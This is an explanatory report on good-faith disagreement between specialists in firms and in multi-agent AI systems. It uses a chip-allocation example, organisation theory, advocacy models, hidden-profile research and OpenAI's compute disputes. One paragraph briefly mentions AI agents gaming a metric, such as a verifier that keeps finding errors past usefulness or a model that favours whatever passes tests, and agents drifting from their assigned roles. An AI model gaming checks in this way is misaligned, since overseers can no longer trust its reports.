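# Disagreement Between Specialists Acting in Good Faith, in Organisations and Multi-Agent AI Systems

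## What is a disagreement between specialists who all act in good faith?

Specialists disagree in good faith when they are responsible for different parts of a shared task and recommend different courses of action, although all of them want the whole organisation to succeed and none seeks private gain. A hospital's surgeons and its budget office may disagree in this way over a new operating theatre, or a manufacturer's engineers and sales staff over a launch date. Organisation theorists have studied such conflicts inside firms since the mid-twentieth century. Economists have modelled them, and social choice theorists have asked how a group with differing judgements can reach one decision. More recently, builders of AI systems in which several programs divide up a task have run into similar conflicts.

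In this report, a *specialist* is a person or AI agent responsible for one part of a shared task, with its own knowledge and its own measure of success. A *shared decision* is a choice that binds several specialists. *Good faith* means wanting the whole organisation to succeed and seeking no private gain, while seeing or weighing things from one's own part of it. Good faith does not require impartiality. A finance chief who worries about cash more than anyone else does is still acting in good faith, as long as the worry is about the company's cash.

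### Four recommendations for 1,000 chips

Suppose a company has 1,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and must decide what to do with them next quarter. Plan A is to do a large training run, which would produce a stronger model. Plan B is to launch a product and use the chips to serve the new customers. Plan C is to hold the capacity and cash in reserve, in case of a bad quarter or a better opportunity.

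The research lead recommends A, the product lead B and the finance lead C. The infrastructure lead, whose staff keep the machines running, wants a reduced version of A that trains on 700 chips and keeps 300 as spares. Nobody's pay or promotion depends on the answer. But a chip can only do one job at a time, so the four cannot each carry out their own plan.

The specialists could disagree because they have different information, hold different beliefs about what will happen, or weigh the outcomes differently. The effect of each difference is easiest to see if we introduce them one at a time.

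One cause of disagreement is that specialists have different information. The infrastructure lead has read fault logs showing that 200 of the chips overheat under sustained load. A large training run typically works its chips in lockstep, so one failure can halt everything until engineers restart from a saved copy. A dead chip does less harm when serving customers, because it only slows some requests. The research lead has not seen the logs and would also ask for spares after reading them, so sharing the logs would end the disagreement.

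Specialists can also read the same logs, budgets and market studies and still expect different outcomes. Suppose a successful training run would bring in $100 million and a failed one nothing, while the launch would reliably bring in $45 million. The research lead, who has seen runs recover from bad starts, puts the chance of success at 60%, which makes the run worth $60 million on average. The product lead, who has seen many release dates slip, puts it at 30%, which makes the run worth $30 million. The run is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 45%. Both leads have already read the documents, so circulating them again will not help, but a small pilot run or a review of how each lead's past forecasts turned out might.

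Finally, suppose the four agree on both the facts and the odds. Plan A still yields a better model next year, B yields revenue now, and C yields a cushion. No log or pilot run can show how much model quality next year is worth a given sum this quarter. The specialists can bargain over this, or the company can authorise someone to decide it or change the results each specialist is accountable for.

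Mistaking one of these cases for another leads to the wrong remedy. If the specialists disagree about weights, sharing information will not settle the matter. If they disagree about the fault logs, a chief executive who simply picks a side may start a training run that needs 1,000 chips when only 800 work. Funding half a training run as a compromise between a 60% forecast and a 30% forecast may produce neither a model nor a launch. One rough check is to ask each specialist what they would recommend if they accepted the other's numbers. A research lead who would switch to B at a 30% chance of success has a different forecast from the product lead, while one who would still choose A probably has different weights. In practice the sources are mixed, and people cannot always tell which of them is influencing their view.

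### Between a team and a rivalry

Two related cases are better known. In a *team problem*, which economists study in team theory, all members have the same objective but different information, so the difficulty is getting the right facts to the right person. In a conflict between self-interested parties, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over a house, each side wants something for itself and doesn't mind if the other does worse. The four leads fall between these cases because each cares about the whole company, but about some parts of it more than others.

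A simple formula captures the middle case. Write rᵢ for the results of specialist i's own part under some plan. The specialist prefers the plan with the highest value of

Uᵢ = λ · rᵢ + (1 − λ) · (the sum of all the other parts' results)

where λ (lambda) is a number between one half and one. At λ = ½ every part counts equally, so all the specialists rank the plans by the company's total, as in a team problem. At λ = 1 a specialist looks only at its own part. Any value above one half means some *own-division bias*, the extra weight a specialist puts on the results of its own part over those of the others. If R is the company's total, the same formula can be written as Uᵢ = (1 − λ) · R + (2λ − 1) · rᵢ. In other words, a specialist cares about the total and then counts its own part a bit extra.

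It takes less bias than one might think to split the four. Suppose they all accept the following figures, invented for illustration, for what each plan would bring to each part of the company, in millions of dollars.

| Part of the company | A: training run | Reduced A | B: launch | C: reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 14 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Product | 7 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
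| Infrastructure | 4 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Whole company | 30 | 29 | 28 | 27 |

With λ at 0.5, everyone picks A. At λ = 0.6, when each lead counts a dollar in its own part as worth 1.5 dollars elsewhere, all four recommend something different. The product lead scores B at 14.0 and A at 13.4. The finance lead scores C at 13.4 and A at 13.0, and the infrastructure lead scores the reduced run at 13.4 and the full one at 12.8. The research lead is equally biased but still picks A, because the plan that is best for the company happens also to be best for research. The four-way split appears once λ passes about 0.58. This depends on the figures. When the plans differ widely in total value, only a much stronger bias makes the leads disagree.

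The example assumes the results are certain. If they are uncertain, each specialist maximises the expected value of U given what it knows. The formula then includes all three sources of disagreement, which are the information the specialist has, its beliefs (the probabilities it uses), and the weights in λ.

The formula leaves out private gain. Even a research lead with λ = 1 wants good results for research, not a larger salary. The two motives can be very hard for an outsider to tell apart, especially when a bonus depends on the department's results, because then the same recommendation serves both.

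### The same terms for AI agents

An *LLM agent* is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that someone has given a role, tools and the ability to act over many steps. A *sub-agent* handles one part of a task inside a larger system. The *orchestrator* is the agent that divides the task among sub-agents and combines their results. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, in which a user's agent passes a request to an orchestrator, which assigns the work to a planner, a retriever and a verifier.

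The same paper compares such systems with ordinary companies. In a company, management sets the goals, while contracts, the visibility of the work and the balance of risk and reward shape people's incentives. In a system of LLM agents, the goals come from the user or the provider, and the incentives come from a reward function that someone specifies in the design or at deployment. So the people who set an AI agent's goals and incentives also create its partial view of the whole, although they may not have noticed doing so.

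Suppose the company replaces its four leads with four AI agents. An agent can acquire a narrow view in at least four ways. The most obvious is a role prompt, a standing instruction such as "you are the finance analyst; protect the company's cash". A sub-task can also narrow the view without mentioning a role, since an agent assigned only to estimate how many chips the launch needs has no reason to consider training runs. A metric can have the same effect, as when the system scores a verifier by the number of errors it finds and the verifier keeps finding them past the point of usefulness. The fourth way is through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so a model rewarded for passing software tests may come to favour what passes tests. An engineer can rewrite a role prompt in a minute, but changing a disposition acquired in training generally requires more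 training.

"Good faith", in the sense used here, mostly still has meaning for such agents, since an agent with no salary or career lacks the usual private gains. But a human finance lead usually knows a fair amount about the rest of the company and gives it somewhat less weight, while a sub-agent may not know about the rest of its system at all. It then behaves as if λ in the formula were 1 because nobody mentioned the other parts in its instructions, and adding a few sentences might fix that.

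Xian and colleagues point out that LLM agents do not always keep to their assigned roles over many turns of conversation, a problem that standard theories of organisation do not yet cover. When a finance agent drops its objection to the training run, it may have heard a good argument, or it may just have drifted from its role.

They also distinguish two ways of dividing the work, using medical systems as the example. One design gives each agent a field of knowledge, such as cardiology or radiology, and then pools their opinions. The other gives each agent a few steps in a fixed workflow. Open disagreement over a shared decision is more likely in the first design, because several agents judge the same patient. In the second, disagreement may appear only as a mismatch between one step and the next.

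### How OpenAI divides its computing power

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, faces the accelerator problem in practice. Its chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units). Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, called them "zero sum" on the podcast BG2Pod and said that not having more of them forces very hard trade-offs.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an autumn 2025 interview, a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, that when chips run short, research almost always gets them ahead of products, though it may give some up temporarily when a new feature goes viral. Within research, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, rank a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months. Chen described this process in a podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). He said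 that exploratory research takes more computing power than training the models themselves, and that the hardest decisions concern projects "we just can't fund right now". He added that researchers get very creative about "backroom deals" for GPUs.

In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and not enough computing power for both. He said the pain of deciding who gets what "goes up, not down, over time". That September, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he was asked whether ChatGPT's success with consumers had drawn chips and attention away from business customers. Brockman answered that the company argues about this all the time, that some people can take almost any side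 of it, "and they all have a point". His answer is a good short description of disagreement in good faith, though he is one of the people in charge.

The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports a different account from the losing side, citing people close to the company. They say researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", and those working on anything other than language models were often refused or given too little to test their ideas. Teams building image and video models felt neglected. Chen replied that pairing research with real-world deployment makes the science stronger because feedback comes faster.

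Specialists in good faith don't always disagree across departmental lines. Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model can keep learning from new data without losing what it knew. Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* cites people close to Tworek, who say that the leadership turned down requests for computing power and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki and Tworek's departure. Both were researchers at OpenAI. The natural guess is that they differed over which line of research would pay off, which would make this a disagreement about beliefs.

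The best-documented dispute is over computing power that OpenAI promised to one of its teams. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and publicly committed to it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About six anonymous sources told Fortune's AI editor that the team never got close to that amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It drew far less from the regular budget, which the company revises every quarter. Researchers can ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. In May 2024 both heads of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike,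 left, and OpenAI dissolved it.

The motives are unclear. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune, so its article has no explanation from anyone who made the decisions, and each of the three sources of disagreement fits part of the story. Nobody told the team how to count the 20%. One source said that it could have meant a fifth every year, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Two honest people can disagree about whether anyone is breaking a promise that vague.

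Beliefs may have differed as well. After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman wrote that they favoured rigorous testing of models under development, which Kahn reads as a move away from theoretical work on future systems. Leike's own explanation was about the weight given to safety, which he said had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn's sources also point to politics. In their view, when Sutskever fell out with Altman in November 2023, the team lost the only member with enough standing to get it chips. One source, however, said the team had been short of chips from the start.

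Good faith is an assumption in this case. Kahn writes that the episode calls into question how serious OpenAI ever was about the pledge. Employees also held equity in the company, so most people on both sides had some private stake. The reporting establishes a pattern of refusals, but leaders could have refused because they expected less from the team's research, because they cared less about its results, or because they had never meant to keep the promise.

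Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, reported that Brockman told staff in December 2026 that the company's guiding measure would now be "time-discounted revenue". This measure, the present value of future sales, replaces the number of users. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*, staff are to weigh every project's direct effect on revenue before taking it on, although they are also asked in the memo to resist business pressures that "get in the way of the mission".

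This is a change of weights by the company's leaders. A researcher who wants chips for a ten-year project now has to defend a forecast of what the project will earn, and the decision may depend heavily on how steeply the company discounts money that arrives in year ten. The change does not necessarily overturn Altman's rule that research comes first, because Chen has argued that a company that wins at research will find the revenue easy to create.

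## Why are specialists given different objectives in the first place?

Most organisations give the sales department a sales target and the factory a cost target, and accept that the two will sometimes clash. A company could try to prevent such disputes by giving every specialist the same goal, which in the formula above would mean setting λ to one half for everyone. OpenAI partly did this when it asked staff to weigh each project's effect on revenue. One reason most organisations don't is that a goal as broad as the company's success gives a person little guidance about what to do next. Another is that someone assigned to argue one side may find facts that a neutral person would not bother to look for.

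### Sub-goals and limited attention

James March and Herbert Simon, two founders of modern organisation theory, gave the classic explanation in their 1958 book *Organizations*. Nobody can keep a whole company in mind when making a decision. So an organisation works out the means to its overall goal, treats each one as what March and Simon called a sub-goal, and divides these further until each is small enough for one unit to handle. For example, "make the company prosper" becomes "build a better model", which becomes "finish a large training run by June".

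People can also check their progress towards a sub-goal. March and Simon called a goal *operational* if there is some way to tell whether an action serves it. A research lead can tell whether a code change speeds up the training run, but can't tell whether it helps the company prosper, at least not in time to decide whether to make it. So even a specialist who cares only about the company will mostly use a sub-goal to make decisions. This may account for some of what looks like bias towards one's own division. The lead may give research extra weight because the lead knows how to estimate its results.

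The drawback is that sub-goals shape what people notice. March and Simon described three ways this happens. Individuals pick out the facts that fit what they are working on and explain away some of the others. Members of a department talk mostly to one another, so they keep hearing the same concerns. The division of labour also determines which facts reach them, since a sales manager spends the day with customers and a factory manager with machines.

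*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) calls Simon surprisingly positive about how rationally organisations collect information and reach decisions, and considers his confidence misplaced in light of the failures at Boeing, Purdue Pharma and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. The people who divide a goal into sub-goals also have limited attention, and they can leave something out.

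AI systems run into a similar limit. Xian and colleagues point out that a single agent with many tools has to understand and compare all of them, which takes a more capable model. A large set of tools also makes errors in choosing and calling them more likely. Dividing the tools among specialised agents leaves each with fewer to handle, but creates more ways for the agents to miscoordinate. So the case for dividing the labour applies quite well to AI systems too. The case for dividing the objectives is weaker, because a designer can paste the company's overall goal into every agent's instructions with almost no effort. But each agent would still need a way to tell whether its next step serves that goal.

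### Do executives see only their own department's problems?

DeWitt Dearborn and Simon tested the idea about attention in a short study, also published in 1958. At a company training programme, 23 executives from one large manufacturing firm read a long business case that described a steel company and its history with little evaluation. Before any class discussion, each executive wrote down the most important problem facing the steel company, meaning the one that a new president should deal with first.

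Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Three of those five executives from outside sales worked in accounting, in jobs that involved analysing the profitability of products. Four of the five production executives said the company needed to clarify its organisation, compared with four of the other 18. The executives had no stake in the steel company, and the instructor had asked them to think like its president, but they still seem to have viewed its problems from the perspective of their own departments.

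This is a small sample from a single firm, and the question allowed only one answer, so an executive who noticed five problems and put sales first would have given the same answer as one who noticed only sales. Later researchers got different results. Walsh (1988), in *Selectivity and selective perception*, recorded managers' full work histories and their beliefs about business, then measured how they processed information about a loosely defined decision. The managers did not appear to be "simple-minded information processors". Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, found in a field study of top executives that the functions they had worked in had no effect on which changes they perceived in their organisations' environments.

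*The selective perception of managers revisited* (Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 1997) replicates both Dearborn and Simon's study and Walsh's, and attributes part of the conflict between their conclusions to their different procedures. Managers perceived more broadly when the researchers encouraged them to identify more problems. Experience in a function still had some effect, but mostly on what managers failed to perceive, which Beyer and colleagues call "selective imperception".

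So specialists probably notice a wider range of problems than they prioritise. If a chief executive asks four department leads for the single biggest risk in next quarter's plan, each may name one from their own department's work. Their lists should overlap more if the chief executive asks for every risk they can think of, although each lead may still have blind spots.

### Lawrence and Lorsch's ten firms

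Sub-goals may narrow people's views, but Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School found that whether a company does better when its departments think alike depends on its industry. In *Organization and environment* (1967), they compared ten American firms. Six made plastics, where technology and markets were changing quickly. Two made standardised containers, where little changed from year to year, and two made packaged foods, which fell in between. In the container and food industries, they paired a successful firm with a less successful one. They judged success by changes in profit and sales over five years and by the share of sales from new products.

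They interviewed and surveyed several dozen upper and middle managers in each firm to measure *differentiation*, meaning how far departments differed in outlook and structure. They compared goals by asking whether managers cared most about the market, about cost and efficiency, or about science. They compared time horizons by asking how much of a manager's time went into work that would affect profits within a month, within a year or only after several years. They used a questionnaire to gauge working style, meaning whether a manager attended more to the task or to relations with colleagues. They also compared how formal the departments were, for example in their layers of management and how often bosses reviewed results.

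They defined *integration* as the quality of cooperation between departments that had to work together. Managers rated each pair of departments on a seven-point scale, from full unity of effort to relations that could hardly be worse. The scores were as follows.

| Industry and performance | Differentiation | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Plastics, high | 10.7 | 5.6 |
| Plastics, low | 9.0 | 5.1 |
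| Foods, high | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Foods, low | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Containers, high | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Containers, low | 5.7 | 4.8 |

In plastics and foods, the better performers had departments that differed more and also cooperated better, even though within a given firm the departments that differed most usually found it hardest to cooperate. In containers, the successful firm's departments differed no more than its rival's but cooperated better. Its customers wanted prompt delivery and steady quality, so a research department with a five-year horizon would have had little to do. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on the classics of organisation studies, places this work in the contingency school, which holds that the best way to organise depends on a firm's circumstances.

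The successful plastics firms achieved cooperation by setting up separate departments and cross-functional teams to bring the specialists together, rather than by making scientists think like salespeople. The people who did this well tended to have goals and time horizons between those of the departments they were linking, and the specialists listened to them because of their knowledge rather than their rank.

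Lawrence and Lorsch also looked at how managers handled conflict. They gave managers a set of old sayings and asked how well each described their firm. Some sayings stood for *confrontation*, bringing the disagreement into the open and working on it until there is a solution. Others stood for *smoothing*, playing down the disagreement to keep relations pleasant, or *forcing*, in which the more powerful side imposes its view. The better performers relied more on confrontation than the others. When it failed, the leading plastics firms were more likely to fall back on forcing than on smoothing. That makes some sense, since forcing at least produces a decision, while smoothing leaves the disagreement between research and production managers unresolved.

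Ten firms is a small sample, and the comparisons in foods and containers each rest on a single pair. All ten were American manufacturers in the 1960s. The study is also a snapshot, so success may explain some of the cooperation. Managers in a growing firm have more to share out, and may give their colleagues in other departments kinder ratings. And a manager's choice of sayings is only indirect evidence of what happens in meetings. I would therefore not—

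on this evidence alone—tell a company to make its departments more different. The study does count against the simpler view that differences between departments are a defect to remove.

### Two advocates or one neutral analyst

Economists have another argument for dividing objectives, based on who will make the effort to gather information. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole set it out in *Advocates* (1999). Courts are the standard example, since a defence lawyer argues for the client, a prosecutor argues against the client, and neither has the job of being impartial. Beniers, Dur and Swank restate and extend the model in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003).

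Suppose the company currently splits its chips evenly between research and product. There may be evidence that research should get more, and there may be separate evidence that product should. If only one kind turns up, head office moves chips to the side it favours. If both turn up, they cancel out and the split stays even, as it does if neither turns up. Looking for either kind takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. Head office can recognise good evidence but cannot write a contract that pays for it, because no outside party could verify what counts, so it can only base pay on the decision.

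Say that head office hires one neutral analyst and pays a bonus w if the split changes in either direction. Searching on one side gives the analyst an expected payoff of

x · w − K

while searching on both sides gives

2x(1 − x) · w − 2K

because the split changes only if exactly one of the two searches succeeds. The second search therefore adds x(1 − 2x) · w to the expected bonus. When x is above one half this is negative, so no bonus, however large, will get the analyst to look at both sides. A second piece of evidence is more likely to destroy the bonus than to earn it.

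When x is lower, a big enough bonus works but is expensive. If K is $10,000 and x is 0.4, the bonus has to be at least $125,000, and the analyst expects to collect $60,000 for $20,000 worth of effort.

Suppose head office instead hires two advocates and pays each one only if the decision goes that advocate's way. Each wins with probability x(1 − x), so a bonus of K / (x(1 − x)), or about $41,700, gives each an expected $10,000, which just covers the effort. Head office gets both searches for an expected $20,000. The same bonus works at x = 0.6, where no bonus could get the single analyst to search twice.

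The result depends on head office being unable to pay for evidence directly. If it could pay $25,000 for each sound piece of evidence at x = 0.4, one analyst would search on both sides. This matters for AI agents because they do not mind effort as employees do, and a designer can instruct them to look for evidence on both sides. Designers can also check some evidence automatically, for instance by confirming that a fault log contains the figure an agent cites. The argument for advocates probably applies best to agents whose training rewards them only for the final decision, since they might learn to stop looking after the first good piece of evidence.

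The advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model are motivated by bonuses, so they are not quite specialists in good faith. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, get a related result with an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision-maker but starts from a different belief about the facts. A research lead who is more confident than the chief executive that the training run will work expects new evidence to change the chief executive's mind, and so has more reason to look for it. The lead also has reason to avoid having nothing to report, because the chief executive may take silence as a sign of bad news. Che and Kartik find that an adviser whose opinion is further from the decision-maker's gathers more information but reveals less of it.

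### When advocates hide evidence

The main weakness of the advocacy system is that advocates can hide evidence that hurts their case. While looking for evidence of customer demand, a product lead may discover that customers are leaving. An advocate has no incentive to report this, while a more impartial investigator would have some. The company may then keep its current split because the product lead hid the bad news and the other side found nothing.

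A single analyst who can hide evidence tends to produce too much change, whereas advocates who hide it tend to produce too little. After finding a good case for each side, the analyst can discard one and collect the bonus for a change. This makes the analyst work harder, because a second search can now only help. But at x = 0.6, the analyst will hold both pieces of evidence 36% of the time and pass on only one. Which arrangement is better depends partly on whether too much change or too little does more harm.

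Advocacy can also go wrong in Kim's model of lawsuits, where the way the opposing parties gather evidence can leave the judge more uncertain and the decision less accurate than a centralised procedure would.

The order in which advocates search also affects what head office must pay them. If both search over two periods and the research side finds its evidence first, the best the product side can then do is restore the status quo. Beniers and colleagues show that head office must therefore pay for the status quo too, so it sometimes pays an advocate who has done nothing. Having the advocates search one after the other avoids much of this cost, because head office can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found, but the decision is slower or the search less thorough. Many European governments draw up budgets in roughly this order, with spending ministries first arguing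 for more money and the finance ministry then looking for cuts.

Beniers and colleagues also describe a model by Rotemberg and Saloner that is closer to everyday company life. A firm must choose between extending its existing production, which the production department prefers, and adding a new product, which the sales department prefers. If the firm leans towards extending production, the sales department searches for evidence first. The production department needs to search only if sales finds some, so the firm saves the cost of a second search whenever sales finds nothing.

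A narrow objective can also make a refusal believable. Suppose a project has already used up $40 million and needs another $10 million to produce $15 million of benefits, of which $8 million is cash. Someone who cares about the company's total will pay, since the $40 million is gone either way. The project's staff can foresee this, so they have little reason to keep the original budget tight. The economist János Kornai called this problem the *soft budget constraint*. A finance lead who takes control when costs run over, and who counts only cash, will refuse to pay. This helps to prevent the problem, but the company will sometimes abandon a project worth finishing.

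### Do prompted roles make AI agents contribute different things?

Human departments differ in their training, contacts and information, but agents running on the same language model may differ only in a few lines of instructions. Telling one of these agents that it is the finance analyst might change what it investigates, or might only make it mention cash flow more often.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a guessing game. In each round, ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know the group's size, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents react the same way, they raise their numbers together and overshoot, then lower them together and undershoot. They need to react differently,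 for example with some changing their numbers while others keep theirs fixed. Human groups can solve the game reliably by settling into such roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, age, occupation, personality traits and values. In the third, agents received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do and how their own actions might affect the group.

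The personas changed the agents' wording. One agent explained its guess by appealing to its experience, "whether it's corraling cattle or wrangling numbers". The personas also changed the numbers that agents proposed. Riedl compared each guess with an equal share of the target, then checked whether a statistical model fitted better when it gave each agent its own typical level, or its own rate of change over time. Groups with personas showed more of these differences between agents than groups without, and groups with the extra instruction showed more still.

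But agents can differ without complementing one another. Riedl also measured how much the guesses of three agents together revealed about the group's error in the next round, which he treats as a sign of coordination. After corrections for chance and for trends over time, this measure was around zero for groups with only the rules and for groups with personas, even though personas gave the agents stable habits. It was clearly positive only when agents were also told to think about the others.

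The prompts didn't clearly improve results either. With GPT-4.1, success rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions, although a follow-up analysis gave tentative evidence that the extra instruction helped slightly by improving coordination. Three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, succeeded more often with the added prompts than with the rules alone. A smaller Llama model mostly failed to stop overshooting and undershooting. Qwen3's agents sometimes got stuck in endless chains of reasoning as they tried to reconcile their own search strategies with the group's feedback.

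Riedl's experiment differs from a dispute over chips because its personas gave agents life stories rather than an objective like a finance lead's. All the agents also had the same information, so the game could not test whether a role leads an agent to find different evidence. The models were much less capable than those in use at the end of 2026. Still, the results suggest that designers should include something about the other roles in each role prompt, and should not treat an agent's distinctive voice as proof that it is contributing something distinctive.

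A more direct check would be to swap two agents' role prompts, or remove one prompt, and see whether the facts and figures that reach the orchestrator change. If only the phrasing changes, the designer could give the agents different documents and tools instead. A finance agent with access to the accounts can contribute information that the research agent cannot, provided it passes that information on.

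## Why do specialists fail to share what they know?

Even when everyone wants the same thing, nobody has time to look for every fact, report it and read everyone else's reports. In the early 1970s, the economists Marschak and Radner studied this problem in *Economic Theory of Teams*, assuming that team members share both goals and beliefs about the odds. They asked what each member should observe and report, and how each should act on the partial knowledge that results.

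### When is a message worth its cost?

Suppose neither the research lead nor the infrastructure lead is biased toward their own division. The research lead must choose between a full training run on 1,000 chips and a reduced run. The infrastructure lead can find out whether the chips overheat. A full run is worth $30 million to the company if the chips are sound and $5 million if they overheat, while a reduced run is worth $24 million either way. Both leads put the chance of overheating at 20%.

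If the research lead hears nothing, the full run is worth 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = $25 million on average, slightly more than the reduced run. If the infrastructure lead reports what the logs show, the research lead can choose the full run when the chips are sound and the reduced run when they are not, which is worth 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 24 = $28.8 million on average. The report therefore adds $3.8 million and is worth paying for if it costs less than that.

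A report has value only if it might change what somebody does. With a 2% chance of overheating, the same report would add just $380,000. If overheating cut the value of the full run to $25 million instead of $5 million, the research lead would go ahead anyway, and the report would be worth nothing, however alarming it looked to an engineer. The report is worth the most, about $4.6 million, when the chance of overheating is 24%, the point at which the two runs look equally good to the research lead.

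The leads can also save money by agreeing on when to report. Suppose each report costs $500,000 in senior people's time. If the infrastructure lead reports only when the chips overheat, the average cost falls to $100,000, and the research lead loses nothing, because silence now means that the chips are fine. But this works only if the infrastructure lead knows what the research lead is planning. An infrastructure lead who believes that research has already settled on a reduced run has no reason to report the overheating.

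The best rule for two people with two options is easy to work out on paper, but larger problems are much harder. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general case is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein and colleagues (2002) proved that no efficient method can exist for finding the best plan when even two agents act over many steps on different information.

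Not everyone needs to know everything. Groves and Radner (1972) modelled a firm in which a resource manager divides scarce resources among managers who each run one enterprise, and calculated the best decision rules for several kinds of message. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) uses a similar model to compare a team in which everyone knows everything with one in which the resource manager knows everything but each local manager knows only the local conditions. For a large team, telling everyone everything adds almost nothing to average output, provided that conditions in one part of the team are independent of those in another. So the product lead may not need to read the research team's logs, as long as whoever divides the chips has the relevant facts from both teams. A fault in a cooling system that they share would be an exception, because it affects both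 teams at once.

### Facts and estimates

Specialists sometimes exaggerate to win an argument, but an honest message can also leave out what matters. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. There are two equally likely types. If the agents tell each other the types, they know whether the order is right. If they share only their estimates of the chance of a match, each reports 50% whichever type it saw, so neither learns anything.

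In other cases, sharing estimates is enough. Chu and Shen gave three agents separate, noisy sensor readings from the same machine, and could combine the agents' probabilities into exactly the answer that the raw readings supported. Each reading was evidence by itself, whereas a connector type is uninformative until someone compares it with the other connector type. In a test with 60 pairs of orders and products, pooling the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, and sharing the specifications gave 60.

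Department heads usually bring their conclusions to a meeting without the reasons behind them. Suppose the research lead knows that a run needs a certain batch of chips, and the product lead knows that the batch will arrive late. They would have to combine these facts to see that the run will be delayed. If they report only their estimates of success, 60% and 30%, the chief executive can average the two numbers, but the average won't account for the delay.

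It also helps if specialists find out what others need to know before sharing. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had a table of up to 64 error codes with the correct repair decision for each, and another agent knew which code had come up. The first agent could send only a short message, which could not always fit the whole table, and the final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the second agent sent the code first, the final answer was right in all 100.

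### The hidden profile

Unlike the agents in the connector example, people often do not know what information they are missing. Garold Stasser and William Titus studied this problem in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. In some groups, every member read the same full descriptions, which clearly favoured one candidate. In others, each member read partial descriptions that left out some of the best candidate's strengths, so a rival looked better to most of them, although the group as a whole still had all the facts. Of the groups with full descriptions, 83% chose the best candidate, compared with fewer than a quarter of the groups with partial ones.

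Psychologists call a task a *hidden profile* when the facts that everyone holds favour a wrong option and only pooling the private facts reveals the right one.

Part of the explanation is simple probability, as Stasser and his colleagues later pointed out. Suppose each member mentions any given fact with probability p. If n members know the fact, the chance that it comes up at all is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

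Private knowledge can go unshared even when nobody is secretive or biased, because a fact that more people know has more chances to be mentioned. If each person who knows a fact has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it, then in a group of four, a fact that everyone knows comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. In a group of seven, the shared fact comes up 92% of the time and the private one still only 30%.

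Preferences make the problem worse because members arrive favouring the option that their own facts support and tend to look for confirmation. Facts that more members held before the meeting also carry more weight in the group's judgement, which psychologists call the *common-knowledge effect*. If four people read a fact in the same memo, their agreement on it can feel like four pieces of evidence.

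*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined the results of 65 studies. Groups mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of the private ones, a difference of about two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the facts.

Ordinary meetings may fail less often than these figures suggest, because experimenters build hidden profiles so that the commonly known facts mislead. In a company, the facts that everyone knows will often support the right decision, and a group that never discusses the private ones may still decide well. Failing to share private facts is most dangerous when specialists were hired because they know things the others don't.

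### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts the hidden profile for AI agents in a set of 65 tasks called HiddenBench. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire has blocked that truck. Although none of these facts is decisive alone, together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill.

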